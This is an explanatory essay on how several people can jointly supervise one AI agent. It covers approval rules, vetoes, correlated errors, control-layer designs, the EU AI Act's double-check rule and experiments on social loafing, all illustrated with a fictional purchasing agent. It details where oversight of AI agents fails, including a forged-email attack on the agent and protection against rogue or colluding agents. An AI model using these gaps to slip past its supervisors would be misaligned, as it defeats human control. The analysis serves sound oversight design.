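# How several people can jointly supervise one AI system: approval, information, conflicting instructions and responsibility

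## What it means for several people to supervise one AI system

Joint supervision is the oversight of one AI system by two or more people, at the same time or in turn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, describes it in hospitals and air traffic control. A radiologist corrects a diagnostic program's output for one patient, while a clinical safety officer monitors how the program performs across many patients. Air traffic controllers accept or override computed flight paths in their own sector, and a supervisor oversees several sectors at once. AI agents bring the same arrangement into ordinary offices. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that use other software to carry out a task over many steps.

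Take a company that buys its supplies through such an agent. The agent reads an engineer's request, searches suppliers' catalogues, asks for quotes, fills in an order and issues the payment instruction. Three people supervise it. The project lead wants the right part by the right date, the budget holder guards the money, and the security officer looks out for fraud and for leaks of company data. (The company is fictional, and so are its figures.)

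### Oversight and the four conditions

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity by one or more people who monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The aim is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a research seminar held in Germany in the summer of 2025, similarly defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risk.

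Under this definition, oversight must be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd invoice has not exercised it, because nobody gave her that role. Oversight can be only part of someone's job. The project lead both uses the purchasing agent and oversees it, much as a radiologist can use a diagnostic program and correct it. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by the drop in the likelihood and severity of harm, so a committee that meets every week without reducing either is not effective.

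"Intervention" here includes correcting an output, halting a process, retraining the system, flagging a case and passing a decision to someone else. Flagging reduces risk only if another person acts on the flag, so a supervisor can intervene often without changing anything.

What does a person need in order to be good at this? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions, and count an overseer as effective if and only if that person meets all of them:

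- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button is broken. The amount a person needs varies: a factory robot may call for a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough to overrule the ranking and report the problem.
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. It does not have to be perfect knowledge.
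- *Self-control* means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and carry it through. Sleep deprivation undermines it. So does a job like watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, if it is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to mitigate the risk, with due weight for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour may have all the power, knowledge and self-control in the world.

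Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call an overseer effective if that person is effective enough for the context.

### How the conditions come apart

All four definitions are about a single person. Sterz and colleagues allow that two people who each meet the conditions are both responsible, but for simplicity they leave out the responsibility of a group as such. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also covers only a single principal, meaning a person whose instructions and interests the AI system is meant to serve. It explains that the control architecture could accommodate several principals, but that the analysis of responsibility is hard to extend to them.

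The difficulty is partly logical. Effective oversight needs at least one person who has both epistemic access and causal power. In a group, one person can easily have epistemic access and another causal power, while no one has both. This can't happen with a lone overseer, which is probably why the gap is easy to overlook.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a forged email saying that a supplier has a new bank account, and accepts the change. An hour later, it orders 40 pressure sensors from that supplier for €18,000. The account change appears in the agent's log, but only the security officer reads the log, and only the budget holder can block payments. The budget holder sees a charge of €18,000 against a budget line with €25,000 left and releases it. The project lead confirms that the part number and delivery date are correct. The money goes to a thief even though each of them did the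 assigned check correctly.

A message from the security officer to the budget holder would have closed the gap if it had arrived before the payment went out. If the payment goes out half an hour after the order and the officer reads the log at the end of the day, the message comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, similarly describes consulting a human only after an irreversible act as notification rather than control. It makes little difference whether the late message comes from the agent or from a colleague.

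Supervisors can share knowledge, but not the alertness that self-control requires. A well-rested security officer cannot help an exhausted budget holder unless she has her own means of intervening. Dividing the work can improve supervisors' intentions by separating duties that conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection. These duties conflict when correcting unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Similarly, the project lead has a strong reason to approve a doubtful supplier when a deadline is close. The company can give that check to someone who is not responsible for the deadline.

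The law does not obviously settle how far such splitting may go. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The text that Sterz and colleagues analysed lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as appropriate to the circumstances, including understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The list seems to leave open whether each overseer needs every ability or only the group as a whole does.

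### Who sees, who can act, who answers

The pattern of links among the supervisors and the AI system is the *topology* of the arrangement. It is easiest to draw as three graphs, that is, three sets of arrows laid over the same people. In the first, an arrow runs from the agent to everyone who receives information about it, and from one person to another where they pass that information on. In the second, an arrow runs from a person to the agent if that person can change or stop what it does. In the third, an arrow runs from each supervisor to whoever will demand an explanation when something goes wrong. For the purchasing agent the arrows look like this:

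| Supervisor | Sees | Can do | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | The request, the agent's plan, the shortlist of suppliers | Change the request; cancel an order before it goes out | Head of engineering, for late or wrong parts |
| Budget holder | The amount, the budget line, the money left | Release or block a payment | Finance director, for overspending |
| Security officer | The full log, including suppliers' bank details | Warn the other two | Head of security, for fraud and leaks |

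*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines all three graphs in its definition of oversight: keeping an agent's activity visible so that "operationally responsible humans" can interpret it and intervene. This works well when the same people can see the activity, intervene and are responsible, which is not the case in the table. The security officer has the best view and answers for fraud, yet no arrow runs from her to the agent. Gaube and colleagues warn that such structures, which give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so, create an illusion of control.

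The company could repair the arrangement in the second graph, by letting her suspend the agent, or in the first, by sending her warnings straight to the budget holder's payment screen. Letting her suspend the agent means that a mistaken suspicion can halt all purchasing, while sending warnings works only if the budget holder reads them.

The number of supervisors reveals little about how an agent is supervised. Each of three supervisors either has or lacks a view of the agent, a control over it and someone to answer to. That makes nine yes-or-no choices and 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, not counting any links between the supervisors themselves. Only 8 of them give all three people both a view and a control. But a company that counts anyone with at least one of the three links can claim that "three people oversee the agent" in 7³ = 343 of them. The arrangements vary even more than this count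 suggests, because two links of the same kind can differ greatly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level command, and that someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds, so the security officer's access to the full log may be of little practical use.

The same mismatch appears in a case that Gaube and colleagues worked out in detail. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The hiring manager sees individual applicants and has a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors, but she can intervene only by ignoring the score and judging the applicant herself. The scoring module can be stopped by a technician, who monitors benchmarks across groups of applicants, or by the compliance officers, who judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.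 If the transcription fails on a particular accent, the hiring manager may well be the first to notice, but she has to persuade someone else to switch the module off. Writing down the roles also revealed a risk of diffused responsibility between two formally designated overseers. The case was a design exercise by experts, not a study of a working company, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does suggest that the mismatch is easy to create unintentionally.

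### The basic forms, and a different problem

Joint supervision takes four basic forms. Several people can make the same check, as when the project lead and the budget holder both read every order. They can form a chain of escalation, in which the first supervisor passes hard cases to someone with more authority or expertise. They can divide the work by subject, as the three supervisors at the purchasing company do. Or they can all have the ability to give the system commands at the same time. These forms can be combined. For example, the real-time, systemic and compliance layers that Gaube and colleagues distinguish mix escalation with division by subject.

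One person supervising many machines faces a different problem. Langer and colleagues discuss a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of autonomous vehicles, who does not watch them continuously but is called away from other work whenever a vehicle reports a critical situation. The overseer's attention is scarce. When several people supervise one machine, they may have plenty of attention between them, and the difficulty is coordinating it.

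Robotics researchers drew this distinction early. In *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, Yanco and Drury (2004) record the ratio of people to robots as a deliberately unreduced fraction, so two people with two robots count as 2/2, not 1. The purchasing agent has a ratio of 3/1, and one supervisor with three agents would have 1/3. The ratio does not show whether the people agree before they give a command, so Yanco and Drury add a second category with eight values, in which "team" means that the members coordinate first. One human or a human team can direct one robot, a robot team or multiple separate robots, while multiple uncoordinated humans can direct one robot or a robot team. Yanco and Drury omit the ninth combination, multiple uncoordinated humans with multiple separate robots, because they believe that some coordination has to happen among the humans or among the robots.

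Two of the classification's eight values describe several people with one machine. In "human team, one robot", the people agree on a single command. *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Yanco and Drury, 2002), the first version of the classification, gives the example of a firefighter and a medical technician agreeing on how to direct a robot that searches a damaged building for a victim. In "multiple humans, one robot", each person sends a separate command and the robot has to resolve any conflict between them. Yanco and Drury's example is a delivery robot that one person sends for a sandwich and another for a steak. The robot might serve whoever asked first.

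The purchasing agent can fall under either value on the same day. If the three supervisors meet and send one decision, they are a human team. If the project lead tells the agent to buy the faster part and the budget holder tells it to buy the cheaper one, they are multiple humans, and "first come, first served" looks like a poor way to choose. The classification's arrows stand for commands going out and sensor data coming back, so it has no obvious way to show a supervisor who only reads or only blocks, or to show who answers to whom.

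### The trouble with "operator"

Much of the literature calls the person in charge of a machine its operator, but the word has at least three meanings. In a set of roles that Yanco and Drury take from the robotics researcher Scholtz, an operator steps in to steer the robot or change its behaviour, while a supervisor monitors it without direct control. Gaube and colleagues mostly use "users/operators" for the people who do a task with the AI system, as distinct from those who oversee it, though one person may hold both roles. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for those who build products on Anthropic's programming interface, and counts them among the model's principals, along with Anthropic and end users.

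"The operator" in "the operator may stop the purchasing agent" could mean the person controlling the agent, an employee who uses it to order parts, or the company that deployed it. If it means the company, none of the three supervisors is the operator. "Supervisor" is the safer word for someone whose job is to monitor an AI system and who can intervene, although this meaning is somewhat broader than Scholtz's.

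### Why add a supervisor at all

Organisations have three main reasons for having several people supervise one AI system, and these require different arrangements of supervisors. The most familiar reason is to catch errors, because one person may notice what another has missed. At least two people must then be able to see the same thing. This arrangement is prone to social loafing, people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

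Another reason is that a supervisor may need technical, legal or social knowledge to recognise a risk, and few people have all three. Gaube and colleagues sketch a division of work in which one person monitors single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between the front line and the developers. Here the supervisors should see different information, since a second person checking the same information would add little.

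The last purpose is to prevent abuse by one person, and neither a shared view nor a separate one is enough for this. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) treats the problem formally, with AI agents in place of people. In its example, a company lets one agent decide which lake each factory dumps a pollutant into, then replaces it with three agents that share control of the decisions. If the fish in a lake then die, two agents are responsible, so each serves as a safety net for the other. This "two-oversight" protects against a single rogue agent, and (*k*+1)-oversight protects against *k* colluding agents. Two agents are enough for two-oversight if the company distributes control between them in the right way. The protection depends on who controls which decision, and the number of agents matters only insofar as it makes a suitable distribution possible.

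It seems plausible that the counting in this result carries over to people, even if the psychology does not. If it does, a dishonest budget holder poses little threat to the purchasing company as long as the project lead can recognise a bad order and cancel it. If those two collude, the company needs a third person with control over the agent. The security officer cannot fill that role because they can only send warnings to the other two.

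## Approval rules: unanimity, quorum, single approval and veto

Suppose the purchasing company repairs its arrangement and lets all three supervisors approve or refuse an order before the agent places it. It then needs an *approval rule*, which turns their votes into one decision on whether to act. Under unanimity every supervisor must agree, and under single approval one is enough. A *quorum*, or *k*-of-*n* rule, requires at least *k* approvals from *n* supervisors, so unanimity is the case *k* = *n* and single approval is the case *k* = 1. A *veto* lets one supervisor block an action whatever the others decide.

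### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Supervisors can mistakenly approve bad actions or block good ones. The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies how such mistakes combine under different organisational structures. In its *hierarchy*, a lower bureau forwards the projects it accepts to a higher bureau for a second review, so a project needs both approvals. In its *polyarchy*, two firms decide independently, and a project that one rejects goes to the other, so one approval is enough.

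If each examiner independently passes a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. It is also the probability that the examiners disagree, since the two structures treat unanimous verdicts alike. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether to accept projects with a split vote. Sah and Stiglitz show that the polyarchy earns more if such projects are, on average, worth accepting.

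Suppose two supervisors of the purchasing agent review each order independently, and each approves a bad order with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.9. They will disagree on 32% of bad orders and 18% of good ones. If 5% of all orders are bad, only about 9% of the orders they disagree on are bad, because good orders are much more common. Approving those orders is better than blocking them unless approving a bad order does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

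### The quorum formula

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to a committee of *n* people who all examine every project and accept it if at least *k* of them approve. The probability of acceptance is

P(*k*, *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

Each term is the probability that exactly *j* people approve, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. For a bad order under a two-of-three rule, the sum is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

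We can compare the rules by their expected loss per order. If blocking a good order counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.05 × (loss from passing a bad order) × (share of bad orders passed) + 0.95 × (share of good orders blocked). This excludes the supervisors' time.

| Rule | Bad orders passed | Good orders passed | Loss if a bad order costs 10 | Loss if a bad order costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
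| One supervisor alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.195 | 1.095 |
| Either of two | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.190 | 1.810 |
| Both of two | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.201 | 0.381 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.972 | 0.079 | 0.547 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.261 | 0.297 |

Three-person unanimity has the lowest loss, about 0.30, when a bad order causes a loss of 100. When a bad order causes a loss of 10, two-of-three approval is best, at about 0.08. The best rule changes when a bad order causes a loss of about 48. Two-person unanimity, which is probably what most people picture as "joint approval", is never the sole best rule in the table, although it ties with the other two at that point. When a bad order causes a loss of 10, it does slightly worse than one supervisor alone, because the second supervisor adds more loss by wrongly refusing orders than he or she prevents by catching bad ones.

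Sah and Stiglitz derive some general results that fit this pattern. The best quorum is larger when the mix of projects is worse. When a committee grows, its quorum should grow too, but by less than the number of new members. If people pass bad projects as often as they block good ones, and an unscreened project breaks even on average, majority rule is best. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a note on the same models, concludes that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually suboptimal. In the example, two-of-three beats both extremes for any cost between about 1.3 and 48.

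Counting the supervisors' time narrows the gap between the rules. A company can save some of that time by asking supervisors one after another. Under three-person unanimity, the second supervisor sees only the orders that the first has passed, which lowers the average from 3 reviews per order to about 2.6. Under single approval by any of three people, the average falls to about 1.2, since most orders are good and the first supervisor usually passes them. Asking in turn delays decisions, and Sah and Stiglitz note that the delay is longest in a hierarchy and shortest in a committee whose members all review at once.

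In the formula, *p* is fixed, but a supervisor who knows the rule may behave differently under it. In the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz also let the examiners choose how strict to be. Examiners in a polyarchy are stricter, because nobody rechecks what they accept and another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see. Examiners in a hierarchy can be more lenient. In a worked case where good and bad projects have equal stakes, the polyarchy then does better when fewer than half the projects are good, which roughly reverses the result for fixed error rates.

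In this model, it is sensible for a supervisor to be more lenient when someone else also checks. Social loafing may also raise error rates, and experiments on shared monitoring try to measure this effect. Either way, the company can't assume that error rates measured for each supervisor alone will hold under a joint rule.

### When supervisors make the same mistakes

The figures in the table also assume that supervisors err independently, but they often make *correlated errors*, mistakes they share because they have the same information, training or trust in the AI. Suppose the project lead copies the budget holder's vote half the time and judges independently otherwise. A bad order then gets both approvals with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, three times the 0.04 in the table. Under any two-person rule, copying half the time moves the results halfway back to those of a single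 supervisor. If one approval is enough, this lowers the share of bad orders that go through from 0.36 to 0.28, but fewer good orders go through as well.

Supervisors' errors can be correlated even if nobody copies anybody. Suppose three quarters of the bad orders are crude forgeries that no supervisor would pass, and the rest are skilful forgeries that each supervisor passes with probability 0.8. On average, a supervisor still passes 0.2 of the bad orders. But three-person unanimity now lets through 0.128 of them, 16 times as many as in the table, and two-of-three approval lets through 0.224, which is more than one supervisor alone would pass.

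This seems at odds with Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic mathematical argument for majority voting. According to the theorem, if jurors vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority of an odd number of them is more likely to be right than any single juror. As the jury grows, the majority's probability of being right approaches certainty. As the theorem predicts, the two-of-three rule in the table passes fewer bad orders and more good ones than a lone supervisor. No other rule in the table does both.

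Skilful forgeries violate the assumption that supervisors' votes are independent. Krishna Ladha examined correlated votes in 1992, and research in this area broadly shows that the majority keeps its advantage as long as the correlation is low enough, though how low depends on the model. Kaniovski (2008) proved that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate only beyond that. A company with three supervisors may well be below that size. It would probably gain more from having one of them phone the supplier on a number already on file than from hiring a fourth to read the same screen.

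### Starting, stopping and the price of a veto

If a quorum rule requires *k* of *n* approvals for an order, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. Requiring everyone's approval is therefore the same as giving everyone a veto. Sah and Stiglitz prove this equivalence for their two-person structures, provided that coordination costs nothing.

In an office, responding takes time, and people don't always do it. Suppose each of two supervisors responds in time to 90% of orders. If the agent waits for two approvals, silence counts as refusal, and 3.2% of bad orders and 65.6% of good ones go through. If the agent goes ahead unless someone objects, silence counts as consent, and 7.8% of bad orders and 82.8% of good ones go through. The supervisors' judgment is the same in both cases, but more than twice as many bad orders go through under the second rule, only because it treats silence as consent.

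Starting an action and stopping one already under way need different rules because a wrongful stop often does little harm. A refused order may mean a missed delivery, whereas a ten-minute pause while someone checks a bank account usually causes little loss. Letting any one of three supervisors stop the agent amounts to requiring unanimity for it to continue. If a needless pause costs a tenth as much as a needless refusal, unanimity is better than a two-of-three rule once a bad order costs more than about 5 times as much as a needless refusal. If the pause and the refusal cost the same, that threshold is 48 times. There is therefore a good case for letting the security officer halt the agent alone, even if she cannot approve anything alone.

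Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. If any one supervisor can restart it, a project lead with a deadline can undo the security officer's stop a minute later. Requiring two people to restart it prevents this. The system must also be designed so that a stop leaves things in a tolerable state. For example, if someone halts an agent after it has placed a replacement order but before it has cancelled the original, the company is left with two orders.

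Vetoes over new orders lead to larger losses. Suppose an order needs two of three approvals, including the security officer's. If she is no better a judge than her colleagues, the expected loss is 0.14 when a bad order causes a loss of 10, nearly twice that of plain two-of-three. When a bad order causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.46, well above the 0.30 of full unanimity. But if her training lets her approve only 5% of bad orders while her colleagues approve 20%, the latter figure drops to 0.19, compared with 0.27 for full unanimity and 0.31 for plain two-of-three given the same expertise. A veto makes most sense for someone who is unusually good at spotting the mistake it is meant to prevent.

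Each additional required approval also lengthens the wait. Suppose three supervisors are asked at the same time, all approve, and their reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The first approval then arrives after 20 minutes on average, the second after 50 and the third after 110. Unanimity requires waiting for the slowest person, as does any rule that gives that person a veto.

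Waiting doesn't resolve some disagreements. The project lead may reject every supplier that can't deliver by Friday, while the budget holder rejects those that can because they charge too much. The agent then buys nothing, although nobody chose that outcome. Anyone content with the status quo benefits from deadlock and so has a reason not to compromise. The company can set a deadline after which a default applies, or have the supervisors escalate the case.

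### Two designs for AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 turn such rules into software. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a control layer that checks an agent's actions against declared constraints while the agent runs. It combines the authority of several principals in two ways. Under *all-of*, every relevant principal must have given authority and not revoked it. For example, a purchase may need the requester's authorisation, a manager's approval and a budget release from finance. Under *any-of*, one qualified principal is enough, so any senior clinician could, for example, authorise an emergency exception.

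All-of is the default. Whoever configures the system must explicitly declare any-of and define who qualifies, since an agent that silently fell back on any-of could act on an incomplete chain of authority. This default seems right for purchases, because repeating a refused request is usually easier than recovering a payment. But all-of and any-of correspond to the hierarchy and the polyarchy, and Besanson does not describe a quorum between them, although a quorum often has the lowest loss in the example.

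SARC sets a time limit for cases where reviewers don't respond. In its sample configuration, an order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a human decision, and the system refuses it if none arrives. Whether this works depends on staffing. By the standard queueing formula that Besanson uses, if two reviewers need six minutes per case and are busy 42% of the time, an order waits a little over a minute on average. If they were busy 90% of the time, the average wait would be about 26 minutes, well past the limit, and the system would refuse many good orders because nobody had looked at them.

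Besanson tested the framework on simulated purchasing, in 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. No order above €50,000 went out without the required approval, compared with about 27 per run when checks came only after the purchase. Two simpler designs also reached zero, so on this point the result supports checking before the action more than SARC in particular. The simulation did not compare all-of with any-of, but it gives a rough idea of how much reviewer time all-of could take. About 160 orders per run went to a reviewer, which is 16 hours of work at six minutes each. If three people had to review each order, it would take 48 hours.

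He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a more flexible rule. Several evaluators receive the same structured record of a proposed action, including its context, its risk and the limits on what the agent may do. Each votes to approve, reject or abstain. With *k* as the number of approvals required and *r* as the number of rejections that block an action, the outcome is:

- *reject* if any evaluator with a veto rejects, or if at least *r* evaluators reject;
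- *approve* if no evaluator with a veto rejects, fewer than *r* reject and at least *k* approve;
- *escalate* in every other case.

The third outcome matters because approval rules differ in how they treat split votes. Suppose the purchasing company sets *k* = 3 and *r* = 2 and gives nobody a veto. An order with three approvals goes through, an order with two rejections fails, and one with two approvals and one rejection goes to the finance director. If she never made a mistake, the expected loss at a cost of 100 would fall from 0.30 under unanimity to about 0.07. But she would have to examine 24% of all orders, and only about 2% of those would be bad, so she would be unlikely to avoid mistakes for long.

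The prototype that He and Yu built has seven evaluators in five classes. Most are programs, and one is a channel to a human. High-risk actions need four approvals from at least three classes. Requiring different classes is a sensible guard against correlated error, and He and Yu warn that evaluators that share a data source or blind spot give less protection than the size of the quorum suggests.

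They tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe or adversarial. It blocked or escalated all 2,400, while checking only against written policy let 336 through. In 200 of the unsafe cases, an evaluator's output was malformed, and approval by a single evaluator would have let 61 of these proceed. This is some evidence for requiring more than one vote, but He and Yu caution that the perfect score shows that the software enforced its configured rules, not that those rules were right. Neither their test nor Besanson's measured how well human supervisors judge, so both designs remain proposals for joint supervision by people.

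### Protection against a dishonest supervisor

Unlike an honest supervisor, who makes mistakes at random, a dishonest one always approves their own fraud. If the budget holder submits a fraudulent order and votes for it, it is certain to pass under single approval. The probability falls to 0.36 under two-of-three, 0.2 if one specific other person must agree and 0.04 if both others must. These figures assume a single attempt. If the budget holder can resubmit a refused order under a new number, and the one other approver judges it afresh each time, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The approvers therefore need to see earlier refusals, and a record of every vote and outcome, like the one in He and Yu's design, would let them do so.

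A dishonest supervisor may instead want to block orders, perhaps to extract a favour, and unanimity lets any supervisor do this. If an order needs approval from *k* of *n* supervisors, *k* must be at least 2 to stop one person from forcing an order through, and at most *n* − 1 to stop one person from blocking it. The smallest rule that satisfies both conditions is two-of-three. To stop *m* dishonest supervisors from either forcing orders through or blocking them, a company needs at least 2*m* + 1 supervisors.

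The best-known rule of this kind is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two authorised people to act together so that no individual can use a weapon alone. In the United States it binds the crews who handle and launch the weapons, but the president can order their use without anyone else's consent. Joint approval constrains only the people whose decisions are subject to it. At the purchasing company, a finance director who can lower the quorum, or temporarily replace an approver who refuses, effectively has single approval whatever the written rule. Changes to the approval rule should therefore need at least as many votes as the actions it governs. Emergencies are a common excuse for exceptions. He and Yu let the number of required votes change in an emergency but keep the record, the narrow limits on the agent's authority and a review afterwards.

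Formal joint approval matters more with an AI agent than with human staff. A budget holder who wants to steal through an employee who makes purchases has to find a willing one or deceive one who might ask questions. If an AI agent simply does what the budget holder tells it, that obstacle is gone unless a second person must also approve the purchase.

Any *k* supervisors who collude can defeat a *k*-of-*n* rule. Raising the quorum makes a conspiracy larger and riskier, but it also makes it easier for one person to block legitimate orders. Choosing approvers who are unlikely to conspire may have fewer drawbacks. If the budget holder's promotion depends on the project lead, for example, their two approvals may give little more protection than one.

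## Whether a second supervisor catches more errors

The EU's AI Act has its own quorum rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, bars an organisation using such a system from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. This exemption could be large, because police and border guards are obvious users of these systems.

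The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give these dates.

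Two independent checks would let through far fewer wrong matches than one. But each person may check less carefully because they know someone else is checking too. Psychologists have studied this for more than 25 years, mostly with machines much simpler than today's AI.

### Two people watching the same machine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether two-person crews are less prone than individuals to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch several gauges and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. A simple program announced these events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and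 gave six wrong recommendations. The participants knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

On average, they overlooked 1.85 of the six events that the program had missed and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a significant difference to either number. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not help them notice the events that the program had missed.

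A second person had plenty of room to help. In a separate experiment in the same report, students without the program overlooked an average of 0.18 of six such events, while students with it overlooked 2.44. However, the co-pilots could check only part of the time because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment with co-pilots counted errors but didn't track whether anyone looked at the gauges, so we can't tell whether the co-pilots didn't look or just didn't notice the problem.

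Later studies measured how often people checked. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues in which some participants believed that a crewmate shared the job of monitoring an automated process. They checked it less often than participants who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. The people working alone did so well that a pair could hardly have done better, so the experiment left open whether two people who each check less still catch more failures together than one diligent person.

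Cymek and colleagues studied whether a second supervisor catches more errors, using 36 participants, almost all of them students, at a simulated control desk for a chemical plant. Besides doing two other tasks, participants had about 48 minutes to verify 144 automatic diagnoses by opening two raw readings for each. Some worked alone. The experimenters told the others that the person at the next desk had the same monitoring task and that only the pair's joint performance counted. People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses.

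The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. That may be slightly too pessimistic. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had picked their checks independently, a pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. On this rough estimate, loafing removed half of the possible gain, and an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to detect the other half. But people with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more, so loafing might cancel more of the gain over a full working day. The experiment also measured only checks, not errors caught, because the automation never failed.

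*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system alone or in pairs. Partners who expected to be judged only as a team each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, and together they outperformed one person. This is probably the most useful finding in the field, because employers can decide whether to give individual feedback.

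If loafing makes each partner catch 25% fewer failures, whether a second supervisor helps depends on how many failures one person would catch alone. Suppose that partners miss failures independently. If one person alone catches 60% of failures, each partner catches 45% and the pair catches about 70%. If one person alone catches 95%, each partner catches about 71% and the pair catches about 92%. Adding a second supervisor therefore reduces the share of failures caught if one person alone would catch more than about 89%.

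### Checking one after the other

In the experiments above, both people watched at the same time. At the purchasing company, the budget holder would more naturally check an order after the project lead has. Such a check is *blinded* if the second person does not know the first person's verdict.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested both kinds in a simulated chemical plant, where participants inspected products for defects alongside two other tasks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that neither inspector reduced their effort when the check was blinded. When second inspectors could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they verified far less and did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. Even so, pairs in both experiments checked more products and found more defects than people working alone.

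Cymek repeated the comparison with a single task that resembled reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 worked in pairs, searching images for rare targets. In the blinded experiment, pairs showed no sign of loafing and found more targets than individuals, but they also raised more false alarms. In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors saw their partner's marks and spent significantly less time on each image. Yet they did not find significantly fewer targets than the first inspectors, and they raised fewer false alarms. These pairs also found more targets than people working alone.

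So people clearly search less when they can see a colleague's verdict, but the resulting increase in missed errors varies. It seems to have been large in the chemical plant and small with the images. Each experiment compared only one kind of check with solo work, so it is hard to say how much blinding itself improves detection. Cymek cites a study of real mammogram readings that compared blinded with unblinded reading. Blinded reading found marginally more cancers, again with slightly more false alarms.

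People also seem to adjust to how good their partner is. In a proofreading experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another experiment, inspectors checked ultrasound images of a copper part after a first inspector had marked only 66% of the flaws. Some heard beforehand that this colleague was very experienced, which ought to have encouraged loafing, but they found as many flaws as the others. The work they saw apparently influenced them more than the colleague's reputation did.

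Unlike nurses, these participants had no patient or employer to worry about. Hospitals have required double checks of medicines for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, and 93.5% of those were fully checked. Only 36 of the checks, 1% of the required number, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, which researchers call a *primed* check.

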